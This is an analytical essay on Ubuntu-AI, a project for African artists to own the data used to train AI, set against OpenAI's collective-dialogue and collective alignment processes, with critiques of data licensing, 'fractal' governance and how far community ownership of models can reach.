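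Licences are even weaker for traditional designs that a community shares. CIPIT's *Rethinking Ownership, Authorship, and Value Creation in Intellectual Property Policy*, a 2026 brief from a Kenyan research centre, points out that copyright favours individual, identifiable creators and offers little protection for knowledge that communities share. If a company didn't like one printer's price for a traditional adinkra symbol, it could photograph the same symbol on someone else's cloth.

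CIPIT wants African governments to require communities' consent and fair compensation when AI developers use such knowledge. It also recommends tiered licences, such as the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, which can set different terms for different users. For example, a local school might get a collection for free while a foreign company would have to share its revenue. These are proposals, and someone would still have to enforce the licences. A cloth printer in Ghana can't realistically sue a company in California over one picture. Ubuntu-AI could perhaps sue on behalf of all its artists, but it would need lawyers and the artists' permission, and the team hasn't described a plan for getting either.

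## Ownership of data as a form of democratic input

OpenAI accepted the team's proposal to work on the economics of AI instead of public deliberation. Eglash told the Stamps School of Art & Design that, ideally, ownership of the AI itself would go to "the folks who are doing most of the hard work in society".

OpenAI had in mind a process that would give people a say as members of the public. Eglash's proposal would instead give people a say because their work goes into the system and they own part of it.

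### A comparison with collective dialogues

Another of the grants went to a team using Remesh, a platform that collects and ranks opinions from large groups. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team used it to write guidelines for AI assistants. Participants answer open questions in their own words and vote on one another's answers. Software then looks for statements supported by groups that usually disagree, and GPT-4 turns these into draft clauses. Experts and members of the public revise the draft before a final vote.

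Konya and colleagues ran the process three times with the US public, on medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Overall support for the guidelines was between 75% and 81%, and it was at least 70% in every group they measured by age, gender, religion, race, education or party. According to OpenAI, every session included a few people who felt strongly that an assistant should never refuse certain questions, and the majority outvoted them.

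| | Collective dialogues | Ubuntu-AI |
|---|---|---|
| What participants supply | Opinions and votes | Pictures, descriptions and prompts |
| What they decide | The content of a proposed guideline | The terms for licensing their own work and, under the plan, how the platform is run |
| What they own | No share of the model or the platform | Their own work and, under the plan, the platform |

A participant in the dialogues can help write a rule for a chatbot that millions of people use, but OpenAI can ignore it. An artist on Ubuntu-AI can refuse an offer for her picture, and her decision is final, but it affects only that picture. The artists' larger powers depend on a handover that has not happened.

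### The argument for starting with ownership

Eglash and colleagues set out the case for their approach in 2024. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Rules for how AI models behave leave economic power where it is.
2. If a few corporations or authoritarian states hold that power, their control over jobs, markets and land use could make the rules irrelevant.
3. Redistributing wealth from the top down, after companies have extracted it, does little to solve the problem.
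4. Therefore, shared rules for AI should grow out of AI and data platforms that communities own.

The first premise is mostly right. A guideline on vaccine information doesn't change who collects the subscription fees. But some rules about behaviour do affect who earns money. If an image generator had to refuse requests to imitate living artists, those artists might keep customers they would otherwise lose.

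The second premise is plausible as long as it includes the word "could". In their conclusion, Eglash and colleagues go further and say that a society which lets AI's owners extend their control over value "need not bother" with deliberation about what AI says, because its democratic mission has already failed. That claim is too strong, because a rule that stops a chatbot from recommending a dangerous dose protects patients whoever owns the chatbot, though the rule's weakness is that the owner can drop it.

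The third premise has the least support. Its evidence comes from communist states, and Eglash and colleagues don't discuss countries such as Denmark, which combine high taxes with prosperity and civil rights. They also want some government help themselves. They praise Los Angeles County for giving worker-owned businesses an advantage in bids for public contracts, and California for letting cities and counties set up public banks. They suggest that similar laws could support AI owned by workers or communities.

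Even if all three premises were true, there would be alternatives to community ownership. Governments could break up large AI companies, or workers could bargain for a share of the profits. Eglash and colleagues consider whether a large company could let its workers manage themselves. They reply that "flat" management often goes with hostility to unions, and cite reports of "Lord of the Flies" behaviour at one such firm. They also say that worker-owned platforms have treated vulnerable gig workers better. But a cooperative that wanted to train a leading AI model would need enormous computing power, unlike a drivers' cooperative, which needs only an app and drivers.

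### Local ownership and global rights

If every community owns and controls its own AI, one might build a chatbot that tells girls that education will harm them. Eglash and colleagues want chatbots everywhere to give the same answer on whether education harms girls, so they propose global rules for universal rights and local ownership for nearly everything else.

They call this arrangement "fractal", after shapes whose parts resemble the whole, as a tree's branches divide in much the same way as its trunk. In their comparison with US law, the Constitution is the trunk, state laws are the branches and neighbourhood ordinances are the twigs. The Constitution changes slowly while ordinances can change overnight, so the system is stable but can adapt. Local laws must normally comply with higher ones, but local pressure can also change the higher laws. Local abolitionists, for example, helped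 to bring about changes in state law and, after a civil war, amendments to the Constitution.

For AI, the trunk would be a small set of rules about human rights that change only after long deliberation. A weavers' guild could own a model and decide how it explains the patterns on funeral cloth, but could not make it deny that vaccines work. The team draws partly on the example of Wikipedia, where editors settle disputes about an article on its discussion page, and policies for the whole site emerge from many such discussions.

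It is hard to decide which questions belong to the trunk. Eglash and colleagues call it common sense that enduring human rights should have the widest reach, but their own history shows the difficulty. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association declined to endorse a universal list of rights, fearing that Western countries would use it to impose their own morality, including laws against homosexuality. Today many people would put gay rights on the universal list, and many governments would object. OpenAI had asked its applicants almost this exact question, whether answers about LGBTQ and women's rights should vary by place. Eglash and colleagues don't answer it in their fractal proposal, or say who would enforce a global rule against a community that owns its own model.

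A fractal structure does not make a system democratic. Eglash and colleagues point out that an authoritarian hierarchy can also have the same shape at every level. They care about whether decisions start at the bottom, and one could argue for that without using trees as an example.

They also suggest using fractals to measure conversations. In an online thread, each comment gets a weight of 1.1 multiplied by itself once for every later reply it led to, so a comment with four later replies has a weight of 1.1<sup>4</sup>, or about 1.5. The team plots the weights on a logarithmic graph to see how quickly the total falls from the largest branches to the smallest. If β is the steepness of that fall, the score is

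$$D = \frac{2 - \beta}{2}$$

A hypothetical thread with β = 0.78 scores 0.61. A low score is supposed to indicate a conversation that is dying out, and a high score one that is sprawling out of control. But Eglash and colleagues say the score can't be interpreted until someone has measured enough real conversations to establish a baseline, which they have not done. The score also doesn't depend on what people write, so an exchange of insults could score the same as a careful debate.

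### What the other teams took for granted

Ubuntu-AI's approach impressed Moats and Ganguly, whose review looked for ideas that the programme treated as too obvious to defend. They compared OpenAI's call with the teams' reports and related publications, and interviewed or emailed representatives of about half the teams. They found six shared assumptions:

- Participation must work at a large scale.
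- It should concern a single, general-purpose model.
- One form of participation can suit everyone.
- The aim is to extract abstract principles.
- People should reach a consensus on those principles.
- The participants should be representative of the public.

Most teams therefore built variations on the same process, in which a sample of people submit statements, vote on them and arrive at principles for a model to follow. Moats and Ganguly argue that a democratic process for a technology is incomplete unless it considers who owns the data and infrastructure. They write that only the Ubuntu-AI team "tried to think through" how an affected community could have some ownership and accountability.

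This is a fair description, but Ubuntu-AI being the only such team isn't strong evidence that it had the better idea. OpenAI had asked for deliberation about model behaviour, and the other teams provided it. Moats and Ganguly also judged the projects mainly from documents and conversations with project leaders, and did not interview artists.

Their own small experiment shows why that might matter. They met a group of teachers in Kolkata who were trying out ChatGPT for writing quizzes, and expected them to complain about Western examples, such as a sentence about a fox. The teachers didn't mind the fox, but one worried that if ChatGPT gave similar questions to schools across the country, students would learn to predict them. African artists might likewise have had a more pressing concern about AI than the ones the Michigan team started with.

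Eglash told Moats and Ganguly in an interview that he wanted local discussions to feed into larger ones, rather than having to choose between small, local participation and large-scale participation. He also wanted to balance hearing everyone with reaching a decision that someone can act on.

### What owning data does not give

If the handover went ahead, the 400 artists would own the whole Ubuntu-AI dataset and could refuse to sell access to it. They would still have no vote on whether ChatGPT gives medical advice, or even on how it describes their cloth. As suppliers, they could attach conditions to a sale, such as requiring a company's chatbot to name the makers whenever it draws on their descriptions. But a company would accept that condition only if it badly wanted the data.

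Eglash and colleagues would reply that communities should own AI systems as well as data, and that agreement should then "bubble up" from them to the global level. They mention one tool that might help by condensing long online discussions in stages. They don't explain why a company outside these communities would follow what the communities agreed. Moats and Ganguly suggest a more modest approach, in which a community takes an openly available model and adapts it heavily for its own tasks. A guild could afford that and could set the rules for its own version, but everyone who kept using ChatGPT would still be subject to OpenAI's rules.

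Another difficulty is that contributors are only part of the public. The artists joined through organisations that vouched for them, and they share an interest in high prices for training data. A school in Kampala that wants a cheap chatbot about African art would benefit from low prices but has no vote. Generative justice gives rights to those who create value, whereas democracy usually gives them to everyone bound by a decision. A farmer who loses work to AI but has never uploaded a picture would have rights only under the democratic principle.

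There are two partial answers to this. First, in the fractal proposal, the wider public would still deliberate about the global rules, so contributors would not decide everything. Second, a representative sample also has problems, because a small group can be represented in proportion to its size and still lose every vote. OpenAI acknowledged in its call that questions about minorities might require more participants from those groups. It makes sense to ask people who print adinkra about decisions that concern it, but there is no reason to give them more say than anyone else in decisions about medical advice.

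The programme's results did not bind OpenAI, which did not promise to buy the artists' data or share ownership of any model. Moats and Ganguly quote Marci Harris, of the civic technology group POPVOX, who called such exercises "market research" if nothing is at stake. The criticism applies to every team, but adopting Eglash's proposal would require OpenAI to give up money and control, whereas it could adopt a guideline on vaccines by changing how it trains a model.

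In a talk published as *Collective Alignment* (2024), Teddy Lee, a product manager at OpenAI, separated four things that people mean by democratising AI: wider use, wider participation in development, shared profits and shared governance. Lee thought governance was probably the most important, because whoever makes the decisions can change the other three. For example, a company can withdraw a chatbot that it now offers for free. On this view, Eglash's team had started in the wrong place by focusing on profits, because whoever makes the decisions could stop sharing them.

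But the same reasoning applies to governance, because a company that sets up a public panel can also close it or ignore its advice. The panel would need a power that the company couldn't take away. Ownership is one way to get it, and legislation is another. Owning a dataset that the company can do without is not enough, so Lee's argument is a good reason to want more than Ubuntu-AI offers, but not a reason to prefer consultation.

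### Governing the model as well

In *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data*, Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues (2026) divide the control that a creative community can have into three layers. Storage covers where the work is kept and who can access it. Circulation covers the terms on which it is shared, including payment, credit and the right to withdraw it. Learning covers the training of a model and what happens to the model afterwards.

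Perry and colleagues find that some communities already govern the first two layers. One is the TRANSFER Data Trust, a cooperative formed in 2023 when a gallery closed and returned its assets to its artists. Each studio keeps its own archive, backed up at other studios. Members vote every quarter on how to look after the collection and share a commission on sales each year.

They find much less control over learning. For an exhibition at the Serpentine, a London gallery, 15 UK choirs recorded a dataset for training AI. The project appointed a data steward and took legal advice, and the choirs consented to the training. But the choirs do not decide who may adapt the resulting models or what happens to the models after the exhibition. Through consent, contributors can decide whether their work goes into a model, but not who may change the model, sell it or shut it down.

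By this standard, Ubuntu-AI falls short even before training begins. The researchers hold the collection, so the artists have less power over storage than TRANSFER's members do. Individual licences give them some control over circulation. As for learning, the team promised them eventual control of the platform but has not published rules for who would govern a model trained on the data. A printer might agree to let her data train a model that explains adinkra, and a company might then use an adapted version to sell designs that compete with hers.

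Withdrawal is harder still, because she could take her picture off the platform, but a model that has already learned from it "does not forget on request", as Perry and colleagues put it. They leave this problem open, along with the question of who would run a shared model. Unpaid upkeep tends to fall to people who can work without pay, and the artists who most need the income are the least likely to have the time.

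Governing a shared model would give artists a real say over that model, but not over ChatGPT, which does not depend on their permission.

### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI continued its work on public input in January 2024, when it announced a Collective Alignment team to collect the public's views on model behaviour and use them to shape its models. Moats and Ganguly report that the team involved members of the Remesh team and of another team that had built up rules from individual cases. Some of their interviewees suspected that OpenAI had never been very interested in the results and already had its own plan.

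The first large exercise appeared in August 2025. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, including Kenya and South Africa, ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of an AI model applying the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Researchers turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

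In *CoVal* (January 2026), Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues released a dataset from the same survey with about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 prompts, many in the participants' own words. A shorter version keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views in the group. In a follow-up test, people preferred the answer that scored higher on these criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

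The participants who contributed to this dataset gave opinions, but they also wrote material that developers can use to evaluate AI models. Eglash's question about who owns such material therefore applies to them too. OpenAI's accounts of the survey describe no ownership stake for them.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) still lists collective alignment among the ways the public can influence the company's models. OpenAI writes that neither the benefits nor the control of AI should be "concentrated in the hands of a few". To prevent this, it proposes wider access and more public feedback, but does not mention shared ownership. Any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from across the company approve the final version.
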